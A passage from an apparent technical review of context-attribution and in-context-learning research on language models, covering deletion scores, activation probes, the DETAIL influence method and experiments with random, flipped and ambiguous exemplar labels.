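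The last two columns suggest that the learned facts may not explain all of this instability. On Qwen3 32B, the top three passages alone provided most or all of the gain in accuracy, yet removing them eliminated less than half of it, so the other three must have contained much of the same information. With this overlap, many deletion scores would be small even before fine-tuning, and slight changes could reorder them. Fine-tuning the models on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change for this reason alone.

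The researchers also tested whether the scores reveal if the model's knowledge came from the passages or from training. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new to the model if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and otherwise as known from training. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could produce the response without any passages. The best result was 52% correct, for TokenShapley on Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Other cut-offs did no better on the two smaller models.

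This test included only questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, both times without any passages. The fine-tuned model could therefore answer without either the new passages or the old ones. An accurate measure of the text's effect might give all six passages low scores, making the two kinds impossible to separate. The result shows that the scores can't be used to label sources, but they may still have measured the text's effect correctly.

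### Whether the score should fall

The study treats a change in ranking as a failure, on the grounds that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned its content. But if attribution is meant to measure the text's effect, a leave-one-out score should fall in this case, because the text now makes less difference. Liu and colleagues' definition of attribution allows for this, since their scoring function takes the model's weights as an input and can rightly produce new scores when the weights change.

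The objection is sound, so the low agreement doesn't show that the methods are unfaithful to the model they explain. Testing that would require comparing each model's scores with the effects of deletions on that same model. The study did run such tests on other datasets with the original models, and ContextCite predicted the effects well, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 for Llama on TyDi QA. The researchers consider these tests insufficient because they can't detect the influence of in-weight knowledge, but this isn't a defect for someone who only wants to know the effect of the text.

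Even on this view, the study has practical consequences. A score describes one prompt with one model, so it can't be carried over to an updated model, and a low score isn't enough reason to discard a passage.

It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary models, because the experiments used fine-tuning in place of pretraining. The researchers chose fine-tuning because the training data of public models is mostly unknown, and it let them control what the models learned. But a model that has just been fine-tuned on a narrow collection of text may store facts differently from one that learned them among trillions of other words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on documents about a single false fact biased a model's internal representations towards that fact, and that mixing in unrelated pretraining text reduced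 the bias. Some of the supposedly new passages may also have been in the models' original training data.

### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied knowledge from ordinary pretraining. The researchers gave six models questions with five retrieved passages and looked for answers containing a number, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. If a model gave the false number, it had followed the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory.

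Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers came from memory. Leave-one-out scores were little help in finding them. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, the scores ranked the two correctly 54 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite, tested on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 deletions per answer, ranked them correctly 51% of the time.

Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of these it switched to the false number when the passages were changed to state it. A low deletion score could easily be misread here as showing that the passages had no influence. Deletion measures the effect of having the passages at all, so it can miss the effect of their content, which replacement measures.

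Replacing a number in the prompt with a false one creates a conflict between the prompt and what the model already knows, so it doesn't show which source the model used when the two agreed. The result also depends on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

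Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's predictions for the number itself with and without the passages. The comparison ordered 78% of pairs correctly on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 65% of the pairs where the model already knew both answers. They concluded that it mostly measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

### Reading the source from the activations

The model's activations might contain information about the source that isn't in its outputs. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for it with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input.

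To train the probe, the researchers needed answers that they knew came from either the passage or the model's memory. They took names of people, places and other entities from Wikipedia passages and tested, with three different prompts, whether the model could produce each name without the passage. If it succeeded at least once, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model had to rely on memory. If it failed all three times, they left the name in and removed a different one, so that the probe couldn't infer the label from whether the passage had a name missing. GPT-4o mini then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

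The main probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers and applies logistic regression. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that used only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording was enough to predict some of the labels but not most of them.

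The researchers then tested the probe on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When the model could answer from memory and the prompt contained an irrelevant paragraph, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a paragraph. Its accuracy was only 72% when an unrelated paragraph contained the words of the answer. When both memory and the paragraph could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the paragraph.

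The 87% is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right figure. In each training example, the model had only one source available, so the probe may have learned to detect whether the answer is in the prompt, which would also produce a high figure here. A benchmark in which the prompt contradicts the model's memory is a better test, since both sources are available and the answer shows which one the model followed. The probe's F1 score there was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe designed for such conflicts. Activations seem to contain some information about which source the model used, but the probe is less accurate than its results on the training task suggest.

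Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found the same ambiguity when they intervened on a model's internal state. They paired runs that gave the same answer, such as "Paris", but only one run's prompt contained a document stating it. When they copied the stored state for the question and answer from one run into the other, the model always reported the source from the run the state was copied from. This state affects the report, but it could represent either the source that was available or the one the model used.

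Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to detect whether a model saw a passage in training by comparing its activations with and without the passage in the prompt. They labelled Wikipedia passages from before 20 March 2017 as seen and passages from after 1 February 2018 as unseen. Across nine models, the method put 71 to 95% of pairs of seen and unseen passages in the right order, but the labels are uncertain because all the models came out years later and may have seen both kinds. The method failed on another benchmark, and Yu and colleagues stress that it can't determine the source of a single answer. A model may have seen a passage in training and still take the answer from the prompt.

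Brink and colleagues also found that errors were more common when the source didn't suit the question. If the model needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant paragraph, the error rate was up to about 70% higher. If it needed the paragraph but relied on memory, the rate was about 30% higher. These are relative increases, so a 20% error rate would rise to as much as about 34% in the first case and about 26% in the second. The comparison doesn't prove that the choice of source caused the errors, and the models also made many mistakes when the probe indicated the right source.

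## Finding which exemplar decided an answer

An exemplar is text the model reads, like any sentence in a document, but it also serves as training data, because the model infers the task from it. In the letter puzzle, the vvv line contains nothing about the letter i. It affects the answer only by ruling out the doubling rule, and only together with another line. An exemplar's effect therefore depends heavily on the other exemplars.

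Even a correctly labelled exemplar can lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative and then rewrote some of them. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film, and changed its label from positive to negative. When they had rewritten all 32, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, although every label was right. Replacing exemplars with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the rewritten exemplars must have misled the model. The accuracy of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed.

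Position also matters, but its effect differs between models. When the researchers rewrote 24 of the 32 exemplars, Llama-2-7B got 81.1% right with the rewritten ones first and 77.6% with them last. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.4% and 97.1% in the same two orders, so the eight ordinary exemplars helped it much more at the start of the prompt than at the end.

Most language models process each exemplar using only the text before it, which may be why the order of exemplars matters so much. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that these models are more sensitive to order than models in which all parts of the prompt can attend to one another.

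Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, added 20 exemplars to a prompt one at a time, in many random orders, using eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the orders, accuracy rose for about the first eight exemplars and then levelled off, but in any single order it kept fluctuating through the twentieth. A single exemplar could make a model much better or much worse than no exemplar, depending on which one it was. A leave-one-out score therefore describes an exemplar's effect in one set and one order, and finding its typical effect requires trying many prompts.

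### Fitting a surrogate to sets of exemplars

Before language models, researchers measured the influence of training data by retraining a model on many random subsets, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, noticed that this takes far less computation with exemplars, because "training" on a subset just means putting it in the prompt.

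They started with 400 candidate exemplars per task and filled each prompt with a random selection of them, up to 52 at a time. For each prompt, they measured the model's accuracy on 200 validation questions. They continued until each exemplar had appeared in about 30 prompts or more, and then computed

influence(j) = average accuracy of prompts with j − average accuracy of prompts without j

They also fitted a linear surrogate to the same results, with one weight per exemplar and the lasso's penalty on large weights. ContextCite later took the same approach with sentences. The surrogate's predictions correlated strongly with the actual accuracy of prompts not used to fit it.

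Across all tasks and models, the two scores selected better exemplars than five other methods, including one that picks exemplars similar to the questions. Some of the lowest-scoring exemplars had visible faults. One wrongly stated that "tea" has different meanings in two sentences about buying and drinking it. The scores did not correlate with an exemplar's length, the predictability of its text, or its similarity to the questions.

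Nguyen and Wong's best-known figure is an accuracy gap of 16.3 percentage points between prompts made from the top-scoring fifth of exemplars and prompts made from the bottom fifth, measured with LLaMA-13B on one set of science questions. Across the 36 model-task combinations for which they list the gap, the median is only about 2 points, and the bottom fifth did better in six of them. The best exemplars also rarely matched between models from different families, so a score found with one model may not hold for another.

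The surrogate gives each exemplar a single weight, regardless of its position in the prompt. To study position, Nguyen and Wong divided 100 exemplars into four groups for prompts with four exemplars each, and tested all 24 possible orders with OPT-6.7B. The average size of an exemplar's influence was about 2 percentage points larger in the last position than in the first. In parallel work, Ting-Yun Chang and Robin Jia included position in the surrogate, which requires more weights and so more prompts to estimate them.

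A high average score also doesn't guarantee that exemplars work well together. Schoch and Ji scored each exemplar by the average accuracy of the prompts containing it, then picked the six highest-scoring ones for Llama-2-13B on a question-answering task. These six gave stable results in any order, but six random exemplars did better, possibly because the chosen six contained much of the same information, which separate scores can't reveal. This test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't outweigh Nguyen and Wong's broader result.

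All these scores measure an exemplar's effect on average accuracy. To explain a single answer, the surrogate has to predict that answer's probability. Zhang and colleagues fitted surrogates to the loss on a single question, with four exemplars per prompt. They evaluated them with the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted and actual rankings. For Qwen3-8B, a linear surrogate scored 0.33 on a sentiment task and 0.43 on a reasoning task about coin flips. Their kernel surrogate, which allows for interactions, scored 0.37 and 0.54. ContextCite reached 0.97 for sentences on TyDi QA. The tasks and models differ, but these results suggest that the effects of exemplars are less additive than those of sentences in a document.

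Fitting a surrogate requires only sets of exemplars and their outcomes, so the method isn't limited to text. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) applies it to a robot controller that looks up recorded demonstrations as it acts. The researchers ran the robot ten times with each of 60 random sets of five demonstrations, then fitted a linear surrogate to its success rate.

### Treating in-context learning as regression

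Surrogates require many runs of the model. In ordinary machine learning, an influence function avoids this by estimating how a fitted model's error on a new case would change if one training item counted slightly more. Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear surrogate gives approximately the same answer as an influence function when the training items barely interact. But an influence function requires weights that depend on the training items, and in-context learning doesn't change the weights.

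*DETAIL* (2024) avoids this problem by assuming that a language model treats its exemplars roughly as a regression would. The method fits such a regression to the model's hidden states, the lists of activations at particular tokens and layers, and then computes each exemplar's influence within the regression.

The program runs the language model once over the whole prompt. For each exemplar i, it takes the hidden state mᵢ from a middle layer at the last token before the label. Earlier research suggests that information about the exemplar's input has collected there. The program codes the exemplar's label as a number yᵢ. It then fits weights β that predict the labels from the hidden states, by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of β. Without the penalty, infinitely many choices of β would fit perfectly, because a hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries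 and a prompt might have only 20 exemplars.

The influence of exemplar i on a query q is

influence(i, q) = n × g_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ = mᵢ(mᵢ·β − yᵢ) + λβ

and n is the number of exemplars. The expression in brackets in gᵢ is the regression's error on exemplar i. The vector gᵢ measures how the exemplar pulls on β, and the pull is strong if the regression predicts its label badly. The vector g_q is the same quantity for the query and its label, and it measures how the error on the query would respond to a change in β.

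K is the sum of mᵢmᵢᵀ over all exemplars, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of K + λI weakens a pull in directions where many exemplars already determine β. A positive influence means giving the exemplar more weight would reduce the error on the query.

Suppose there are three exemplars whose hidden states are all the single number 1. Two have the correct label, +1, and the third has the wrong label, −1. Ignoring the penalty, the best β is the average label, 1/3. For a query with the same hidden state and the label +1, the formula gives these values:

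| | Regression's error | Influence on the query | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct exemplar | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mislabelled exemplar | 1.33 | −0.89 | 1.78 |

The last column uses the exemplar itself as the query. A high self-influence means that the exemplar fits badly with the others, so the score can be used to find wrong labels without knowing the query.

Exemplar order affects the calculation only through the hidden states, which change when the exemplars move. The researchers also used a random projection to compress each hidden state to 1,000 numbers, which made the calculation about ten times faster. Scoring the exemplars on 20 validation questions then took 5 to 10 seconds.

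### Testing DETAIL on noisy and reordered exemplars

The researchers tested DETAIL mainly on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B. They replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, so the models had to learn each letter's meaning from the exemplars.

In one test, 4 of the 20 exemplars in each prompt were given wrong labels. Checking exemplars in order of self-influence found the wrong labels much sooner than using leave-one-out scores, which were barely better than a random order. The two scores measure different things. Leave-one-out measures an exemplar's effect on the answer to the query, and one wrong label among 20 may have almost no effect. A score near zero would then be correct, even though it doesn't help find the error.

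Reordering the exemplars by self-influence raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on three tasks, and by 2.3 to 3.0 points when three of the labels were wrong. The reordering was based on a preliminary experiment, in which a mislabelled exemplar usually did less harm near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. The researchers put the exemplars with the highest self-influence first but arranged the rest differently for different tasks, so anyone with a new task would need to find a suitable arrangement before expecting the same gain.

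They also used DETAIL to choose which exemplars to keep. They scored 20 exemplars by their total influence on 20 validation questions, removed ten and measured accuracy on 120 other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | DETAIL | Integrated gradients | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 74.7 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 60.7 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
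| Sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 |
| News topics | 41.2 | 35.1 | 37.9 |

DETAIL was clearly the most useful method here. The exemplars it selected using Vicuna-7B also beat random ones on GPT-3.5, by an average of 17.9 percentage points. This transfer is useful for choosing exemplars, but it weakens the case for DETAIL as an explanation of a particular model. The scores didn't use GPT-3.5's hidden states, so they must partly reflect which exemplars are good for many models.

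*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It uses influence functions to pick exemplars from a pool covering many tasks. The exemplars were better when influence was computed through RoBERTa, a small separate model, than through a language model's own gradients. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that, in general, an explanation's usefulness isn't evidence that it is faithful.

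### Whether the model behaves like the regression

Apart from its approximations, DETAIL's formula is exact for the regression it fits. The formula describes the language model only if the model uses its exemplars in a way similar to that regression.

There is some evidence that models do. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that a model predicts the label of a new input x as a weighted average of the exemplars' labels:

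predicted label = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

In this formula, K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x is to exemplar i. They found that attention and hidden states in language models behaved as the formula predicts. The formula differs from the regression that DETAIL fits, but both predict a label from the labels of exemplars with similar representations.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on numerical functions they had to learn from exemplars. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a standard method related to DETAIL's. However, two procedures can have similar errors while computing their predictions differently.

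However, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same exemplars by gradient descent. The two differed in their sensitivity to the order of the exemplars and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. The researchers concluded that the equivalence between them "remains an open hypothesis". DETAIL relies on theoretical work showing that a network with suitable weights could perform gradient descent on its exemplars, but that work doesn't establish that ordinary language models do so.

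Askari and colleagues raise a different objection, that influence functions assume a convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss, which language models don't have. This doesn't affect DETAIL's own calculation, because the loss of its regression is convex. But the regression may not match the language model. Comparing the two models' answers on the same prompts, before and after removing exemplars, would test this more directly than measuring whether the scores improve accuracy.

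### Prompts in which one exemplar settles the rule

Attribution methods are hard to judge on natural tasks because nobody knows which exemplar decided the answer. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which all the exemplars but one fit two rules, and the remaining exemplar shows which rule is right. Five of their six tasks have this structure, including the one the letter puzzle comes from. The sixth, associative recall, only requires looking up a letter's value in a list.

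They created 360 questions for each task, with 10, 50 or 100 exemplars in the prompt, and tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The deciding exemplar could appear anywhere except first. For deletion, they masked whole exemplars. For the gradient methods, they added up the scores of each exemplar's tokens. They checked whether the deciding exemplar had the highest score or one of the two highest. Counting the top two is reasonable because the deciding exemplar settles the rule only in combination with another.

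The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task, except the largest model on associative recall, and then used only questions the models answered correctly. Fine-tuning could have taught the models to look for a deciding exemplar, which ordinary models might not do. Without fine-tuning, the models showed similar patterns, but with relatively low scores on three of the tasks.

Deletion generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients did worst. Attention weights mostly failed. Choosing the exemplar whose text was most similar to the question and answer was a fairly strong alternative, but the gradient norm often beat it. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed even on associative recall. Accuracy also depended on the deciding exemplar's position in the prompt.

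The researchers also told each model the right answer and asked it to name the most helpful exemplar. Larger models chose more accurately, especially on associative recall and one other task, whereas the gradient methods tended to do worse with larger models. But as the prompt grew from 10 to 100 exemplars, Gemma-2-2B's own choices became less accurate, while the gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved.

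When the researchers let a version of Gemma-2-27B reason step by step on a task like the letter puzzle, every attribution method did worse. Deletion ranked the deciding exemplar in the top two 17.4% of the time, and the gradient norm did so 37.6%. Deletion gave 82.1% of its total score to the model's own reasoning, and that reasoning can hide the prompt's influence, just as the repeated 36 did in the pencil problem.

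### Why deletion still missed the deciding exemplar

Deletion seems almost certain to succeed in this test, since nobody can work out the rule without the deciding exemplar. The model can still guess it, though. Ye and colleagues removed the deciding exemplar and measured how often Gemma-2-2B gave the right answer anyway, depending on which rule was correct:

| Rule A / rule B | Correct if A is right (%) | Correct if B is right (%) | Deletion's top two include the deciding exemplar (%) |
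|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position / odd letter out | 98.0 | 0.5 | 58.2 |
| Add letters / multiply letters | 34.5 | 65.5 | 93.1 |
| Verb is "like" / object is a city | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Verb ends in -ing / sentence starts with "The" | 98.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| Contains an adjective / is in title case | 68.5 | 31.5 | 59.0 |

On the task in the top row, the model almost always chose the letter in a fixed position. If that was the right rule, deleting the deciding exemplar changed nothing, so its score was near zero. If the other rule was right, deleting that exemplar switched the answer.

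A rough calculation fits this explanation. Each rule was right in half of the questions. Suppose deletion always ranks the deciding exemplar first when the model's default rule is wrong, and ranks the ten exemplars at random when the default is right. The deciding exemplar would then come first 55% of the time and in the top two 60%. The actual figures for this task were 56.0% and 58.2%.

Default rules don't explain everything, however. The model preferred one rule by roughly two to one in both the letter puzzle and the task with adjectives and title case, yet deletion succeeded 93.1% of the time on the first and 59.0% on the second. That ratio measures how often the model followed each rule, not how confident it was. If the model was unsure each time in the letter puzzle, removing the deciding exemplar would noticeably lower the answer's probability even when the answer stayed the same.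 In the other task, it might have been confident each time but followed different rules for different prompts. Measuring the probabilities without the deciding exemplar would test this.

Whether deletion failed is also debatable. If the default rule would have produced the same answer without the exemplar, a score near zero is correct, as it is for facts the model already knows. The test counts this as a failure because it defines the right exemplar by logic rather than by its effect on the model.

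### The disagreement over integrated gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about integrated gradients than Ye and colleagues did. In their 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, they found that the scores reliably captured the influence of individual exemplars on a model's predictions. Later exemplars generally scored higher, as they did with methods that don't use gradients. Datta, Wang and colleagues also examined which prompt formats suit integrated gradients best.

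Datta and colleagues measured how much each exemplar influenced the prediction, while Ye and colleagues looked for the one exemplar that determined the rule. In the letter puzzle, the lines for aa and hh might make iii more probable by showing that the answer should repeat a letter. A method that gave those lines high scores could be right about their influence and still fail to identify the vvv line.

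Ye and colleagues' comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. They used contrastive scores for deletion, the gradient norm and input times gradient, but not for integrated gradients. The integrated gradients scores therefore include support that the right and wrong answers share, such as the evidence that a letter should be repeated.

Their own explanation is that, for a whole set of exemplars, a point halfway along the path from the baseline to the prompt may no longer specify the same task, so the gradient there may be irrelevant to the rule. For a single word such as "excellent", points along the path might instead correspond to weaker words such as "good". Using padding tokens as the baseline instead of zeros made the results even worse.

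In the selection test in *DETAIL*, integrated gradients did no better than random removal. The test measured whether the remaining exemplars helped with other questions. An exemplar can influence one answer without helping with others, so this result also leaves open whether integrated gradients can identify which exemplar decided an answer.

The higher scores for later exemplars need checking for each model. They would make sense for Llama-2-7B, whose performance fell most when Qiu and colleagues rewrote the exemplars nearest the question, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which depended more on the early ones. One could see how much of the disagreement remains by repeating Ye and colleagues' test with contrastive integrated gradients, using only questions where the default rule is wrong and the model needs the deciding exemplar.

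## Changing exemplars to test what the model learned from them

An attribution score can show which exemplar mattered most without showing what the model learned from it. In a sentiment task, the exemplar "A wonderful film → positive" shows the topic, one of the possible answers, the format and the pairing of an input with a label. To find out which of these a model uses, researchers keep the question fixed, change one property of the exemplars and see whether the answers change. They can alter the labels, rewrite the inputs, break the format, reorder the exemplars or choose exemplars that fit more than one rule. The main difficulty is changing only one property at a time.

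### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They put 16 exemplars in each prompt and compared correct labels with labels picked at random from the task's possible answers. Random labels usually lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points across six language models, which had 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and up to 26 datasets.

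Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels meant the prompt no longer showed the possible answers, and scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right set. That loss almost disappeared when the researchers ran the models in reverse, choosing the label that made the input most probable. Exemplars without labels were about as useful as no exemplars, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, and that the models had already learned in training how a review relates to a word like "positive".

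These averages hid large differences between datasets. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels and fitted a line to accuracy on each of 17 datasets. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels they made wrong. The figure for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the latter on a hate speech task. On most of the datasets with the lowest figures, the models did badly even with correct labels, so insensitivity to labels can mean that a model did not learn the task from its exemplars.

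### Flipped labels

Random labels remove the information about which input goes with which label, while flipped labels reverse it. If every favourable review has the label "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", the exemplars define a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' usual meaning. A model that follows this rule should get nearly every question wrong when scored against the original labels.

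In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on six tasks with two labels each, using 16 exemplars per label. When they flipped every exemplar's label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so its answers matched the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the questions. The accuracy of small models changed little and often stayed above 50%. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing but not below it.

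The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Training on instructions made the PaLM models better at using unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With flipped labels, the accuracy of models without this training fell as low as 31% because they followed the flips, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below the level of guessing.

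### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain the apparent conflict by distinguishing two ways of using exemplars. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows and answers from that knowledge. Its prediction for a new input x depends on the exemplars' inputs and labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

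p(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁) … (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, inputs x₁ … xₖ, labels y₁ … yₖ)

In task learning, the model takes the pairing itself from the exemplars. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right on a sentiment task with two equally common labels. If it used only one of these abilities, its accuracy would be:

| Labels in the exemplars | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
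| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Arbitrary symbols, used consistently | 50% | 90% |

The two abilities can be distinguished under the other three conditions, but not with correct labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets, using random labels and arbitrary symbols. With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, but accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more exemplars. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy improved with both model size and the number of exemplars. Given 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with ordinary correct labels.

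Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with no more than 13 billion parameters, which relied mainly on recognising the task. The models that followed flipped labels were larger and saw twice as many exemplars. But even success with arbitrary symbols might not require learning a whole task. A model could recognise that the task is about sentiment and learn only that "0" stands for "positive". Pan, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

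Later results don't fit a simple division by model size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight exemplars to the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on film reviews was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it neither kept to the labels' usual meanings nor reversed them. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, likewise found that flipped labels usually made the predictions of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn flipped relations on tasks that tested whether they understood information in the prompt.

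### When flipping every label changes nothing

If a researcher flips all 32 labels in a sentiment prompt and the model still gives the same answer as before to every test question, the labels did not determine how the model mapped reviews to answers in that setting. A model that took the mapping from the labels would have reversed its answers. The mapping most likely came from the model's weights.

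The model may still have used the exemplars. The flipped prompt keeps the film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative", and the arrow between input and label. These might have led the model to judge sentiment and to answer in one word. Removing the exemplars, or replacing the two labels with other words, could test this. If either change alters the answers, the exemplars contributed something besides the mapping from review to label.

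*In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) shows that exemplar labels can matter a lot even when their correctness doesn't. Liu confirmed that random labels do little harm, then gave all eight exemplars the same label, such as "cat". On questions whose right answer was "dog", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% right, compared with 51 to 86% when the exemplars had both labels. This might be ordinary learning, since the rule "always answer cat" fits all eight exemplars.

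In another test, the exemplars used five nonsense labels, including "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words 42 to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog", which was not one of the labels, less than 0.2%. The labels acted as a list of permitted answers. Liu also traced this effect to particular attention layers. Assigning labels to exemplars at random doesn't change which labels are on the list, which helps explain why it does so little harm.

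### Correct exemplars that mislead

Changing the inputs can do harm even when every label is right, as Qiu and colleagues found when they added negations to exemplars and updated the labels. They also tested models on new sentences rewritten in the same way. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Ordinary test sentences (%) | Rewritten test sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
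| None | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| 32 ordinary | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| 32 rewritten | 56.9 | 88.7 |

Without exemplars, the model handled both kinds of sentence well, so it could understand the negations. With exemplars of one kind, its accuracy on the other kind fell to around 50%. The model probably wasn't confused about the task, because every exemplar and question came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis. Losing useful exemplars doesn't explain the whole drop either, because using neutral facts in their place lowered accuracy much less. The model seems to have learned a narrower rule from the exemplars than "judge the sentiment", perhaps one that linked words like "wonderful" to a label and ignored the negation.

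This explanation doesn't cover every model. The smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models already did poorly on rewritten sentences, and adding 32 rewritten exemplars lowered their accuracy further, to 28.8% and 15.8%.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect in reasoning tasks when they added distracting details to the exemplars but left the worked solutions and answers unchanged. Irrelevant numbers in 16 maths exemplars lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the harder problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, while Llama-2-70B's accuracy rose slightly. In a hard logic task, extra facts and reordered premises lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9% but barely affected Qwen3.5-27B's.

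### Exemplars that fit several rules

A correct exemplar can also be almost useless because it fits too many rules. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, with the USA as the query. Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals, so the answer should be New York, not Washington.

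They tested the effect of such ambiguity by asking two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. One set of exemplars paired countries with distinctive national sports, which identified the rule. The other used sports that might have been chosen for several reasons. These are the results for the larger model, with 235 billion parameters:

| Number of exemplars | Ambiguous (% correct) | Identifying (% correct) |
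|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 |

More exemplars helped only when they identified the rule. Both sets had the same format, so format and number alone can't explain why the exemplars helped. But the sets also contained different countries and sports, which may account for some of the gap.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using arithmetic on remainders after division by 17. The rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication. The exemplar (0, 0) → 0 fits all three, while other pairs of numbers give three different results. Each exemplar shows the result of the true rule with a probability of 0.95, and each of the 16 other numbers with a probability of 0.003125. If the rules disagree, the average evidence for the true rule over a given rival is

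0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.003125) + 0.003125 × ln(0.003125 / 0.95) ≈ 5.41 nats

The first term covers exemplars that show the true rule's result, and the second covers those that happen to show the rival rule's. An exemplar that shows any other number adds nothing, because that number is equally likely under both rules. An ambiguous exemplar also adds nothing, however often it appears. If a quarter of the exemplars identify the rule, the average is 1.35 nats per exemplar.

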